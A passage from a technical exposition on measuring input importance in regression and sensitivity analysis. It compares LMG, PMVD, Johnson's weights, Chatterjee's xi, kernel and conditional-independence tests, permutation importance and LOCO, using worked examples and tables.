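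LMG, named after Lindeman, Merenda and Gold, averages over all the orders with equal weight. For the river, this gives

- X1: (0.50 + 0.095)/2 = 0.30
- X2: (0.405 + 0)/2 = 0.20

The shares add up to 0.50, as they should. In general, each of two inputs receives its unique part plus half of the joint part. LMG is the Shapley value of game theory with R² as the gain to be divided. (Shapley effects extend it to nonlinear models.)

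The proportional marginal variance decomposition (PMVD), which Feldman proposed in 2005, averages over the same orders but gives more weight to those in which the early inputs leave little for later ones to explain. In the river example, putting X1 first leaves nothing for X2 to explain, so this order gets all the weight, and the shares are 0.50 for X1 and 0 for X2. With two inputs, PMVD divides R² in proportion to the squared standardized slopes.

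Johnson's relative weights avoid the orders altogether:

1. Replace the inputs with uncorrelated variables Z1 and Z2 that are as close to the originals as possible, in the sense of least squares. At r = 0.9, Z1 has a correlation of 0.85 with X1 and 0.53 with X2. For Z2 it is the other way round.
2. Square the correlation of each Z with the output. The river gives 0.36 for Z1 and 0.14 for Z2, which add up to R² because the Zs are uncorrelated.
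3. Return these amounts to the original inputs in proportion to the squared correlations between inputs and Zs, which are 0.72 and 0.28. X1 receives 0.72 × 0.36 + 0.28 × 0.14 = 0.30, and X2 receives 0.20.

With two inputs, the result is always identical to LMG. Here are all the measures for the two examples, with r = 0.9 in both:

| Measure | River, own rain | River, next valley | Reservoir, inflow | Reservoir, release |
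| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squared Pearson | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Squared semi-partial | 0.10 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Squared SRC | 0.50 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| SRC × Pearson | 0.50 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |
| LMG and Johnson | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| PMVD | 0.50 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

LMG, Johnson and PMVD all give the suppressor a substantial share. Wilming and colleagues report that a Shapley value based on R² gives it none, but they get zero because they keep the weights of the full model instead of refitting the regression for each subset of inputs, as LMG does. Their shortcut amounts to multiplying the SRC by the Pearson coefficient.

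### What an unused input should receive

The three decompositions assign different shares to the next valley's rain. Clouvel, Iooss and Chabridon (2025), in *Variance-based importance measures for high-dimensional linear model via Johnson indices*, trace the disagreement to two conflicting criteria. Exclusion requires that an input with a slope of zero gets a share of zero. Grouping requires that highly correlated inputs get nearly equal shares. No method can satisfy both when an unused input is almost a copy of a used one. PMVD meets exclusion, while LMG and Johnson's weights meet grouping. Clouvel and colleagues recommend exclusion for an analyst interested in the direct influence of each input, and grouping if the correlations may carry information.

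An example in the documentation of *VIM*, a function in the R package sensitivity, shows how much this can change a ranking. The model is Y = X1 − X2 + 0.5X3 plus a little noise, with a fourth input that it doesn't use. X1 and X4 have a correlation of 0.9, X2 and X3 have one of −0.8, and the two pairs are independent of each other. The example draws 100 random observations, but the exact shares follow from the formulas:

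| Input | Slope | Squared SRC | LMG and Johnson | PMVD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| X2 | −1 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| X3 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| X4 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0 |

LMG ranks X3 above X1, although X1 has twice the slope, because X1 loses credit to an unused input and X3 gains credit from its correlation with X2. This ranking is wrong if importance means how much an input moves the output when the others are held fixed. PMVD correctly ranks X1 above X3, but it gives X1 and X2 different importance despite their equally large slopes, because X2 and X3 reinforce each other.

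On real data, the choice of measure may affect the sizes of the shares more than the ranking. Grömping regressed a fertility index for 182 Swiss provinces on five inputs. All the measures except the order-dependent one ranked education first, and most ranked army examination results second. PMVD gave education a much larger share than LMG did, and the examination a much smaller one.

### Computing cost and uncertainty

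LMG needs a regression on every non-empty subset of the inputs, which means 2^d − 1 regressions, or 1,023 for ten inputs and about 17 billion for 34. PMVD takes even more computation, because its weights depend on the full order in which the inputs enter and not just on which ones have already entered. Johnson's weights need only one matrix decomposition and one regression.

Clouvel and colleagues ran into this limit with data on house sales in Ames, Iowa, which include 79 features per house. They computed Johnson's weights and squared SRCs for the 34 quantitative features, picked the ten most influential, and computed all the measures for those ten. This procedure is sensible, but it compares Johnson's weights and squared SRCs with LMG and PMVD only on features that the first two had already ranked highly. The shares for the ten features also come from a different regression, which omits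 24 features that could act as proxies for them.

Johnson's weights closely approximate LMG but sometimes rank inputs differently. In the three ten-input tests that Clouvel and colleagues report, no listed share differs by more than about 0.003 between the two methods, but two weak inputs in the last test swap places, with shares of 0.011 and 0.010 under LMG and 0.009 and 0.012 under Johnson. Chang and Chen (2025), in *Understanding and Using the Relative Importance Measures Based on Orthogonalization and Reallocation*, made a much broader comparison, with three to ten inputs and thousands of correlation patterns. Agreement in ranking, measured by Kendall's tau (1 for identical orders), averaged 0.94 for three inputs and 0.88 for ten, which means that about three of the 45 pairs among ten inputs are ordered differently.

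The approximation is worst when all the inputs share a strong common trend. Each Z then resembles every input about equally, so step 3 assigns nearly the same importance to each, overrating weak inputs and underrating strong ones. Chang and Chen call this the levelling problem. By their rule of thumb, it becomes a concern for ten inputs when every pair has a correlation of about 0.42, which is common in survey data. They found that an older method by Green, Carroll and DeSarbo approximates LMG better in such cases, though it does badly if a few inputs are nearly redundant.

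Thomas and colleagues argued in 2014 that Johnson's weights are theoretically flawed and should be abandoned. Grömping considers that too harsh and recommends LMG where it is feasible. Chang and Chen defend the weights as one way of approximating LMG. This is a fair defence, but it doesn't justify using the weights when they disagree with LMG.

All of these shares are estimates, and their confidence intervals usually come from the bootstrap, which redraws the observations with replacement many times and recomputes the shares each time. *VIM* does this for LMG and PMVD, with 100 redraws in its example. With ten inputs, 100 redraws would require 102,300 regressions for LMG alone. Groemping, in *Relative Importance for Linear Regression in R*, describes the bootstrap intervals in the package relaimpo as exploratory.

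PMVD is sure to give an unused input a share of zero only if the slopes are known exactly. In the river example with 100 observations, the slope of the next valley's rainfall could come out two standard errors too high, at 0.46. The slope of the river's own rainfall would then typically be about 0.59, because errors in the slopes of positively correlated inputs tend to offset each other. PMVD would give the river's own rainfall a share of 0.32 and the next valley's 0.19, instead of 0.50 and 0. LMG would give them 0.26 and 0.25 instead of 0.30 and 0.20. LMG's shares change less, but they were much closer to begin with, and in this sample they would be nearly equal.

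### Credit for the same information

When inputs are exact copies, the data cannot determine how to divide the credit between them, so lasso and ridge regression could divide it differently. According to *The Importance of Variable Importance* (2022), LMG's shares become equal as the correlation approaches 1, while PMVD's depend on the data. The equal split is only a convention, even though it looks fair. Clouvel, Iooss and Chabridon (2025), in *Importance measures with dependent inputs*, quote Shapley's description of his value as based on "either ignorance or disregard of the social organization of the players".

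The convention can change how inputs rank. Suppose rainfall accounts for 45% of the variance in a river's depth and snowmelt for 25%, and the two are independent. If someone adds a second rain gauge that gives almost the same readings, each gauge's LMG share is about 22.5%, and snowmelt moves into first place even though the river hasn't changed.

Adding the two gauges' shares restores the 45% under any of the three decompositions, because a group of inputs uncorrelated with all the others always receives exactly the variance it explains. In the four-input example, LMG and PMVD both give X1 and X4 a combined 0.33 and X2 and X3 a combined 0.67, and differ only in how they divide each pair. Analysts with clusters of similar inputs can therefore rank the clusters with some confidence, as long as the correlations between clusters are weak.

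Dividing the credit within a cluster requires knowing what causes what. Grömping objects to exclusion because an input with a slope of zero may still be an important cause. Let Y be crop yield and X1 soil moisture, with slopes of 1 and 0 for X1 and X2 and r = 0.9 as before. If X2 is rainfall, which raises the yield only by wetting the soil, an extra unit of rain raises the yield by 0.9. If X2 is the reading of a moisture sensor, changing the reading doesn't affect the yield. The correlations, slopes and R² are the same in both cases, so LMG gives X2 a share of 0.20 in both and PMVD gives it zero in both. An experiment that changed X2 directly would distinguish the two cases.

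## Dependence coefficients that assume no shape

Every coefficient so far is based on a straight line fitted to raw values or ranks. Other coefficients assume nothing about the shape of a relationship. The simplest measure dependence on one input at a time. They detect the U-shaped effects that correlation misses, but they cannot detect a pure interaction, and they give a positive score to an input the model doesn't use if it is correlated with one the model does use. Others adjust for the remaining inputs, as partial correlation does, but they require either a lot of data or some trust in a regression.

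### Chatterjee's ξ

Chatterjee (2021), in *A New Coefficient of Correlation*, proposed a coefficient called ξ (the Greek letter xi), which takes four steps to compute:

1. Sort the runs by the input.
2. In that order, write down the rank of each run's output.
3. Add up the jumps between neighbouring ranks, ignoring their signs.
4. Divide the total by (n² − 1)/3, where n is the number of runs, and subtract the result from 1.

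The divisor is the expected total of the jumps when input and output are unrelated, because two ranks drawn at random differ by (n + 1)/3 on average and there are n − 1 jumps. If the output depends strongly on the input, runs with similar inputs have similar outputs, so the jumps are small and ξ is high. This holds whether the output rises, falls or does both as the input increases.

Here are seven runs of Y = (X − 0.1)², which is nearly symmetric around zero:

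| | | | | | | | |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input X | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Output Y | 9.61 | 4.41 | 1.21 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 3.61 | 8.41 |
| Rank of Y | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The jumps are 2, 2, 2, 1, 2 and 2, a total of 11. Unrelated variables would give 16 on average, so ξ = 1 − 11/16 = 0.31. The Spearman correlation is −0.21 and the Pearson correlation is −0.11.

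ξ is only 0.31 here, although the input determines the output exactly, because seven runs is a very small sample. If the output rose with every step of the input, each jump would be 1 and ξ would be (n − 2)/(n + 1), or 0.625, the largest value possible with seven runs. With 100 runs evenly spaced along the same curve, ξ is 0.94, and the maximum is 0.97.

As the number of independent runs grows, ξ converges to

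ξ = ∫ Var(P(Y ≥ t | X)) dμ(t) / ∫ Var(1{Y ≥ t}) dμ(t)

where 1{Y ≥ t} is 1 if the output reaches the threshold t and 0 otherwise, and μ is the distribution of the output. For each threshold, the numerator contains the variance of this yes-or-no variable that the input explains, and the denominator contains all of its variance. The integrals average both over thresholds drawn from the output's own distribution. Chatterjee proves that the limit always lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 only if input and output are independent, and 1 only if the output is a function of the input.

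An input that changes only the spread of the output therefore has a positive ξ, though the value can be small. Suppose the output is normally distributed around zero, and a two-valued input sets the output's standard deviation to 1 or 3 with equal probability. The input's first-order index is zero and its ξ is 0.04.

### Reading a value of ξ

Chatterjee made ξ asymmetric on purpose, since an analyst usually wants to know whether the output is a function of the input, not the reverse. If X is continuous and symmetric around zero and Y = X², ξ is 1 from X to Y. From Y to X it is 0.25, because knowing Y leaves two possible values of X.

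Chatterjee found that ξ depends strongly on direction in Francis Galton's 1875 data on 700 sweet peas. It is 0.11 from mother size to daughter size, but 0.92 from daughter to mother. Each recorded daughter size, such as 13.77 or 13.92, occurs with only one mother size, so the daughter's size identifies the mother's. The Pearson correlation between the two sizes is 0.35, which does not reveal this pattern. Chatterjee attributes the pattern to a quirk in how the data were collected or recorded.

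The pea data contain many ties in the mother's size, so the order of the runs after sorting is partly arbitrary. Chatterjee broke the ties at random 10,000 times and averaged the results. The Python library SciPy has a function for ξ that breaks ties arbitrarily, according to its documentation. Shuffling the rows first is a sensible precaution, because if the file is already sorted by output, the jumps between tied runs could be artificially small.

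ξ has no sign, so it doesn't show whether an input raises or lowers the output. Negative values do occur in samples, but they have nothing to do with direction. As Yin (2026), in *A Modified Dependence Measure Related to Chatterjee's Rank Correlation*, points out, unrelated variables give a negative ξ about half the time. The lowest possible value is about −0.5, which requires high and low outputs to alternate. Chatterjee reads a large negative value as evidence that the runs are not independent draws.

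The scale also takes some getting used to. For two normally distributed variables with correlation r, Yin gives the formula

ξ = (3/π) arcsin((1 + r²)/2) − ½

For a normal pair with r = 0.9, ξ is 0.58, although a straight line explains 81% of the variance. Different kinds of relationship can also have the same ξ. Limbach (2026), in *Dependence functions based on Chatterjee's rank correlation*, plots three very different scatters that all have a ξ of 0.25, one of them a normal pair with a correlation of 0.64. Ansari and Rockel (2026), in *The exact Spearman rho–footrule region via optimal transport*, derive bounds on how much of the variance of the output's ranks an input explains, given its ξ. When ξ is 0.5, their formulas only place this share between about 9% and 83%.

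ξ uses only ranks, so like other invariant measures it ignores the size of differences, which is a drawback when amounts matter. In the earlier flood example, ξ is higher for rainfall (0.73) than for embankment failure (0.18), although failure accounts for most of the variance in damage.

### Weak relationships

Under independence, ξ varies around zero with a standard deviation of about √(0.4/n). With 100 runs this is 0.063, so a value must exceed roughly 0.10 to be significant at the 5% level. (Chatterjee gives 0.066 as the threshold, which is only about one standard deviation.)

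A test based on ξ often misses weak relationships. Chatterjee's simulations showed that the test has low power against linear and monotonic relationships, meaning that it often fails to detect them. *On the power of Chatterjee rank correlation* (2020) proves that it needs more data than three older rank tests to detect increasingly weak dependence.

Auddy, Deb and Nandy (2021), in *Exact Detection Thresholds for Chatterjee's Correlation*, explain the difficulty. For a weakly correlated normal pair, ξ is about 0.55r², so it shrinks with the square of the correlation while the chance scatter stays the same. Combining Yin's formula with the standard deviation above gives the approximate number of runs at which a 5% test has an even chance of detecting the relationship:

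| Correlation r | ξ | Runs needed, Pearson | Runs needed, ξ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.145 | 15 | 52 |
| 0.3 | 0.050 | 43 | 430 |
| 0.1 | 0.0055 | 384 | 35,500 |

If the correlation falls to a third of its value, the Pearson test needs nine times as many runs and ξ needs about 81 times as many. This makes ξ a poor choice for screening when inputs may have weak, steady effects.

In *A survey of some recent developments in measures of association* (2022), Chatterjee notes that the power of ξ rises in simulations as the signal goes up and down more often, and that nobody has yet proved why. Comparing each run with several neighbours instead of one, as in *On boosting the power of Chatterjee's rank correlation* (2021), improves the power for simpler shapes.

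### Distance correlation and HSIC

Distance correlation, which Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov introduced in 2007, uses the distance between the inputs and the distance between the outputs for every pair of runs. The analyst centres each set of distances by subtracting the average distance for each of the two runs and adding back the overall average. The average product of the centred input and output distances serves as a covariance. Dividing it by the corresponding quantities for the input and output alone, as in a Pearson correlation, and taking the square root gives a number between 0 and 1.

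In a large sample, distance correlation is zero only if the variables are independent, but it reaches 1 only if their relationship is a straight line. If X is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 and Y = X², the Pearson correlation is 0, the distance correlation is 0.56 and ξ is 1.

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) uses similarities instead of distances. A common choice for two values x and x′ is exp(−(x − x′)²/2s²), which is 1 for identical values and near 0 for distant ones. HSIC averages the products of centred similarities, which amounts to adding up squared covariances between many curved functions of the input and of the output. Some of those covariances are nonzero even when the relationship has no linear trend. HSIC depends on the width s and has no fixed maximum that means "fully determined", so it is better for testing dependence than for ranking inputs. Chatterjee has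 the same criticism of most coefficients of this type, and adds that their p-values usually require slow permutation tests, which recompute the coefficient on shuffled data.

Symmetric coefficients have an advantage when neither variable is a function of the other. In *Coverage correlation*, Yang, Azadkia and Wang (2026) generated 1,000 points along a slightly noisy spiral. The pattern is obvious, but ξ stays close to zero because each value of X occurs with several values of Y. Their coefficient measures how much of a plot of ranks remains uncovered after a small square is drawn around each point. Points along a curve leave much more of the plot uncovered than scattered points do. This advantage matters less for ranking a simulator's inputs, because the output is a function of the inputs.

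### First-order indices from one sample

Gamboa and colleagues show that the limit of ξ equals the Cramér–von Mises index, which was already known in sensitivity analysis. This index compares the output's overall distribution with its distribution given the value of an input. Pick-freeze can estimate the index from its pairs of runs, and sorting an ordinary sample by the input produces very similar pairs. Neighbouring runs in the sorted sample have nearly the same value of that input and, if the inputs are independent, unrelated values of all the others.

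Gamboa and colleagues then apply the same idea to the outputs themselves instead of their ranks. Sort the runs by Xi and multiply each output by the next one, treating the first run as the neighbour of the last. The first-order index is approximately

Si ≈ [mean product of neighbouring outputs − (mean output)²] / variance of the output

For the seven runs above, the mean product is 23.12, the squared mean is 16.08 and the variance is 12.16, so the estimate is 0.58. This is below the true index of 1 because neighbouring runs in such a small sample are far apart. Sorting the same runs by each input in turn gives estimates of all the first-order indices, with no extra runs.

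To compare this method with pick-freeze, Gamboa and colleagues used a product of six V-shaped factors, like the eight-input function in Helton and Davis's tests. They gave both methods the same total number of runs and repeated each estimate 500 times. The table shows the mean squared error for the most important input, whose exact index is 0.46:

| Total runs | Pick-freeze | Sorted sample |
| --- | --- | --- |
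| 70 | 0.113 | 0.012 |
| 350 | 0.017 | 0.0023 |
| 700 | 0.0096 | 0.0010 |

With 700 runs, the typical error is about 0.10 for pick-freeze and 0.03 for the sorted sample. Much of this difference arises because pick-freeze must divide the runs into seven sets of 100, and its disadvantage grows with the number of inputs. Neither method can measure the weakest input, whose exact index is 0.038, because the typical error for that input is 0.10 with pick-freeze and 0.04 with the sorted sample. Pick-freeze can also estimate total indices with one more set of runs, whereas the sorted sample gives only first-order indices.

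For a model of blood flow in the brain with 160 uncertain inputs, the Cramér–von Mises indices and a linear regression identified the same three inputs as most important. Linear regression already fits this model well, so the agreement is reassuring about the new indices but does not show that they are needed for it.

### What no pairwise coefficient can find

In the earlier example Y = X1 × X2, with inputs of ±1, Y is independent of each input taken alone, so the limits of ξ, distance correlation and HSIC are all zero.

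Correlated inputs cause the opposite error. In the river example, when rainfall in the two valleys has a correlation of 0.9, ξ is 0.31 for the rain that feeds the river and 0.24 for the rain that doesn't. Avoiding both errors requires a measure of what an input adds once the others are known.

### Partial correlation with curves

Linear partial correlation measures this only if the other inputs have linear effects. Let Z be a standard normal variable, and let X = Z² + noise and Y = Z² + noise, where the two noises have variance 1 and are independent of each other and of Z. Once Z is known, X gives no further information about Y. But Z² is uncorrelated with Z, so the regression lines of X and Y on Z are flat, and subtracting them removes only the means. The residuals have a covariance of Var(Z²) = 2 and variances of 3, which gives a partial correlation of 2/3. This is the population value,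 so a larger sample would only estimate it more precisely.

Shah and Peters (2019), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, replace the lines with whatever regression predicts best, such as a random forest. Their generalised covariance measure (GCM) works as follows:

1. Predict X from Z, predict Y from Z, and compute the residuals of both.
2. Multiply the two residuals of each run.
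3. Divide the average product by the standard deviation of the products, and multiply by √n.

If X adds nothing, the result approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so a value beyond ±2 is evidence that X matters. In the example, regressions that fit the Z² curves well leave only the independent noise terms as residuals, so the average product of the residuals is close to zero.

The regressions can be imperfect. Each residual is the true noise plus a prediction error, so the product of two residuals contains noise times noise, noise times error, and error times error. The first two average out when X adds nothing, but the error-times-error term does not, and in the linear version it is the entire covariance of 2. Shah and Peters show that this term is harmless if the product of the two mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n. With 10,000 runs, this would mean both errors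 are well below 0.01.

Testing the residuals with distance correlation or HSIC can report an effect that doesn't exist, because these measures catch any dependence between the residuals. In an example from Shah and Peters, X and Y are each Z times a separate independent noise. X adds nothing once Z is known, but both residuals are large when Z is far from zero and small when it is near zero, which makes them dependent even though they are uncorrelated. Petersen and Hansen (2021), in *Testing Conditional Independence via Quantile Regression Based Partial Copulas*, avoid this by replacing each value of X and Y with its position in the distribution expected for that value of Z, so a large X counts as unusual only if it is large for its Z.

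### What the GCM misses, and its successors

The GCM detects a dependence only if the covariance of X and Y given Z has a non-zero average over Z. For Y = X² + noise, whether this average is zero depends on how X is related to Z. *The Generalised Kernel Covariance Measure* (Bergen, Sejdinovic and Didelez, 2026) compares several newer tests that address this weakness.

- The weighted GCM multiplies the residuals by a function of Z, so that positive and negative covariances no longer cancel.
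- The projected covariance measure first learns a function of X and Z that helps to predict Y, and then uses it in place of X. For Y = X² + noise it would learn something close to X².
- Bergen and colleagues' own generalised kernel covariance measure (GKCM) applies the idea behind HSIC to the residuals of many curved functions of X and Y at once.

The table shows which dependences each test can detect in a large sample with accurate regressions. In the first three rows, Y = X² + noise, Z is standard normal, and e is independent noise with variance 1.

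| Case | Covariance given Z | GCM | Weighted | Projected | Kernel (GKCM) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X = e | 0 | no | no | yes | yes |
| X = Z + e | 2Z, average 0 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| X = Z² + e | 2Z², average 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Y = X × Z, both ±1 | Z, average 0 | no | yes | yes | no |

The kernel test fails on the ±1 product even though it uses curved functions, because every covariance at Z = 1 cancels its counterpart at Z = −1. Older kernel tests can detect such cases by including Z among the variables they transform. Bergen and colleagues chose not to do this because it may produce too many false alarms in finite samples. Their test allows any regression method, whereas earlier kernel tests relied on one that is unreliable unless it is properly tuned, which is slow. In their simulations, GKCM with tree-based regressions often controlled false alarms better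 than its competitors and had similar or higher power.

The projected measure tests whether X changes the mean of Y once Z is known, which is equivalent to testing whether the total index of X is above zero. This is the most useful property to test when ranking a simulator's inputs. The measure would miss an input that affects only the spread of a noisy output, but a simulator without noise has no such inputs once all the others are known.

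All of these are tests, and a test statistic is a poor measure of importance because it grows with the number of runs. Dividing the covariance of the residuals by their standard deviations would fix this, but rainfall and snowmelt would then both score 1 again in the toy river.

### A conditional version of ξ

Azadkia and Chatterjee (2019), in *A simple measure of conditional dependence*, extend ξ to measure how much X adds to Z. If ξ(Z) is the limit of ξ for all the inputs in Z together, and ξ(X, Z) is the limit with X included, their coefficient is equivalent to

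T = [ξ(X, Z) − ξ(Z)] / [1 − ξ(Z)]

This has the same form as the squared partial correlation, with ξ in place of R². T is 0 only if X adds no information about Y once Z is known, and 1 only if X and Z together determine Y. For the ±1 product, ξ is 0 for either input alone and 1 for both together, so T is 1 for each input and detects the pure interaction.

T also ties the inputs of a simulator without noise. The inputs together always determine the output, so T is 1 for every input that has any effect. It is better to report the numerator of T, which corresponds to the squared semi-partial correlation. Across the toy river's four runs, ξ is 0.6 for rainfall, 0.2 for snowmelt and 1 for both together. Both inputs have a T of 1, but the numerators are 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for rainfall and 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 for snowmelt, so the numerator ranks them correctly. Neither T nor its numerator helps with duplicate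 inputs, which both score 0.

Azadkia and Chatterjee estimate T by finding two neighbours for each run, the run with the most similar Z and the run with the most similar X and Z together. If X matters, the second neighbour's output tends to be closer to the original run's output than the first neighbour's is. The formula compares the ranks of these outputs and needs no regression or tuning. Because the method relies on distances, they recommend standardizing the inputs first.

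The estimate converges to T whatever the distribution of the data, but convergence can be very slow. Azadkia and Chatterjee show that, under mild smoothness conditions, the error shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d), where d is the total number of inputs in X and Z, and they believe this is the true rate. With ten inputs, halving the error would then take 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many runs. Kernel partial correlation, a later generalization by Huang, Deb and Sen, can use more than one neighbour and has better power.

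Azadkia and Chatterjee's selection method, FOCI, builds up a set of inputs to avoid conditioning on all of them at once. It starts with the input that has the highest estimated ξ-like coefficient on its own, then repeatedly adds the one with the highest T given those already chosen. It stops when no remaining input has a positive estimate. This works well if at least one important input shows some effect by itself. When the output is the product of two ±1 inputs among twenty, neither does, so the first choice is left to chance and the method may stop before choosing anything. Azadkia and Chatterjee suggest adding two or more inputs at a time if computing time allows, which would find the pair.

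### Why some assumption is unavoidable

T has a limit of zero only under conditional independence, but Shah and Peters prove that no test can guarantee to settle whether an input adds anything, however much data there is. If the variables are continuous and a test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time for every distribution in which X adds nothing to Z, then its chance of detecting any real effect is also at most 5%, for any number of runs. This is no better than ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5% of the time.

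The proof hides X inside Z. Say that Z is 0.734 and X is 0.582. Changing Z to 0.734000582 moves it by less than a millionth, but anyone who knows all nine digits can now read off X. In data altered this way, X adds nothing to Z, so a valid test must seldom reject. Yet the altered data are almost identical to the original, so the test must seldom reject those either. (The full proof uses binary digits and adds a little noise to keep the variables continuous.)

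Real inputs don't hide copies of each other in their seventh decimal place, but this is an assumption, and every useful test makes one like it. The GCM assumes that the regressions estimate the average X and Y for each Z accurately enough. Shah and Peters prefer this to assumptions about the whole joint distribution because analysts have more practice in choosing a regression that predicts well. The convergence of the nearest-neighbour estimate of T doesn't contradict the theorem, because it guarantees that the estimate will eventually be correct but doesn't give a number of runs at which it must be close.

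The theorem has two exceptions. If Z takes only a few values, an analyst can test for ordinary independence within each group of runs that share a value. The theorem also doesn't apply if the distribution of X given Z is known, as it is for a simulator whose inputs the analyst draws. The analyst can then replace the values of X with fresh draws from that distribution, recompute the coefficient many times, and check whether the original coefficient is unusual compared with the recomputed ones. With recorded data, such as patient records or house sales, the distribution has to be estimated, which again requires assumptions.

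## Permuting an input or refitting without it

Permutation importance and leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) both measure an input by how much worse the predictions get without it, and both detect curved relationships and interactions that correlation misses. When inputs are correlated, the two methods can rank those inputs in opposite orders. Permutation also has the problem of testing the model on combinations of values that never occur in the data.

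### The two procedures

To compute the permutation importance of an input:

1. Measure the model's error, usually the mean squared error, on rows that played no part in fitting it.
2. Shuffle that input's column and leave the output and all the other columns alone.
3. Measure the same model's error on the shuffled rows and subtract the original error.

Analysts usually repeat the shuffle several times and average the results. For LOCO, they delete the column, fit a new model to the remaining inputs, and subtract the original model's error from the new model's.

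Permutation importance therefore measures an input's importance to this model, while LOCO measures its importance to the prediction task. In the earlier example of a model that averages two identical inputs, shuffling either copy raises the squared error by half the input's variance, but the LOCO of each copy is zero.

Both procedures can detect a pure interaction. In the earlier example of Y = X1 × X2, with independent inputs of ±1, shuffling X1 raises the mean squared error from 0 to 2. A model refitted without X1 can do no better than predict 0, so the LOCO for X1 is 1.

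### Why shuffling gives twice the total index

In that example, permutation importance is twice LOCO. The same ratio holds whenever the inputs are independent, the loss is squared error, and the model is the best possible predictor.

The same factor of two appears in the pick-freeze estimate of the total index, which takes half the average squared difference between outputs that share every input except one, then divides by the output's variance. A perfect model's prediction equals the output, so its error after shuffling X1 is the difference between two such outputs, one using the row's own value of X1 and the other using a value from another row. The squared error therefore averages twice the total index times the output's variance.

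For the Ishigami function, a perfect model would have permutation importances of about 15.4 for x1, 12.3 for x2 and 6.7 for x3, even though x2 and x3 have zero correlation with the output.

When inputs are correlated, the score depends on which distribution the new value is drawn from. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026), Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues prove two results for a perfect predictor under squared loss. If the new value is drawn from the input's distribution given the other inputs in the row, the score is twice the ordinary total index. If it is drawn from the input's overall distribution, as in a free shuffle, the score is twice a decorrelated total index, in which the new value is independent of the other inputs.

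Borgonovo and colleagues equate this second index with decorrelated LOCO, which *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (Verdinelli and Wasserman, 2021) defines as the value LOCO would have if the input were independent of the others. The two are exactly equal only if the inputs are independent or the input has no interactions. For example, if Y = X1 × X2 and the inputs are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9, half the free-permutation score is 1.81, decorrelated LOCO is 1, and the ordinary total index times the output's variance is 0.19.

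LOCO is closely related to the restricted version. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (Du, Roeder and Wasserman, 2026) shows that, under squared loss, LOCO equals exactly half of the permutation score with new values drawn given the other inputs. An analyst can therefore compute LOCO either by predicting the output without the input, or by modelling the input from the others and halving the resulting permutation score. This relationship may not hold under other loss functions.

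Both versions assign zero to any input that the others make redundant, even if it is uncorrelated with them. Suppose X2 is symmetric around zero, X1 = X2² and Y = X1. The two inputs are uncorrelated, but either one is enough to predict Y, so both have a LOCO of zero.

### What the measures become in a linear model

In a linear regression, both measures reduce to familiar coefficients. Permutation importance divided by twice the output's variance is the squared SRC. LOCO divided by the output's variance is the squared semi-partial correlation, so LOCO has the same weakness as partial correlation. In the earlier model Y = X1 + X2 + 0.4X3 + e, where X1 and X2 have a correlation of 0.99, the exact values are:

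| Input | Slope | Permutation importance | LOCO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X1 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.02 |
| X2 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.02 |
| X3 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.16 |

LOCO ranks X3 first, at eight times the score of the others. For such cases, Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest leaving out groups of inputs, starting with one input and adding the others to the group in order of their correlation with it. Here, leaving out X1 alone raises the squared error by 0.02, but leaving out X1 and X2 together raises it by 3.98, which shows that X1 and X2 are redundant with each other.

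Bladen and colleagues work out how both measures change with collinearity when there are p inputs. They build each input from its own independent normal variable plus Δ times each of the other inputs' variables. Δ is thus a mixing weight between 0 and 1, and the correlation it produces is usually higher than Δ. They also take the square root of each rise in error, which puts the measures on the scale of a regression slope β:

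Permutation = β√(2Var(X))

LOCO = β(1 − Δ)√(1 + c)

Permutation importance depends only on the slope and the input's spread. LOCO shrinks roughly in proportion to 1 − Δ. The constant c is the share of the lost slope that each remaining input absorbs when the model is refitted. It rises from 0 for independent inputs towards 1/(p − 1) for identical ones, so √(1 + c) is never far from 1. With three inputs and a slope of 1, the formulas give:

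| Δ | Correlation between inputs | Permutation (square root) | LOCO (square root) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.87 |
| 0.50 | 0.83 | 1.73 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.97 | 2.06 | 0.31 |

The values in the permutation column rise only because mixing increases each input's variance. They would stay at 1.41 if the inputs were standardized and the slope kept at 1.

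Bladen and colleagues conjectured the expression for c in the LOCO formula rather than deriving it. They chose the expression that makes LOCO proportional to the regression's t-statistic, and it then matched the observed values in simulations without visible bias. The conjecture is correct because their expression equals the slope on each remaining input in a regression that predicts the dropped input from the others, and least squares uses these slopes to redistribute the dropped input's slope.

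Their simulations used 3 to 12 inputs and 20 to 2,000 rows. For linear regression, both formulas fitted closely, except that LOCO came out too high with few rows and many inputs. They correct this with a factor of √(n/(n − p)), which is 1.58 for 20 rows and 12 inputs. Random forests followed the same trends less exactly. With independent inputs, both measures fell below their formulas, and with strong collinearity LOCO exceeded its formula.

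Forests differ because a tree splits on one input at a time. If two nearly identical inputs each have a slope of 2, a split on either one has about the same effect as a split on a single input with a slope of 4, so early splits tend to use them and their permutation scores rise. If the slopes have opposite signs, the effects cancel and the scores are too low.

### Predictions where there are no data

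Shuffling an input without restriction combines its value from one row with the other inputs of a different row. Borgonovo and colleagues point out that the shuffled data may include retired children, or people who finished high school before they were born. A model can return a prediction for such a row, but it has to extrapolate.

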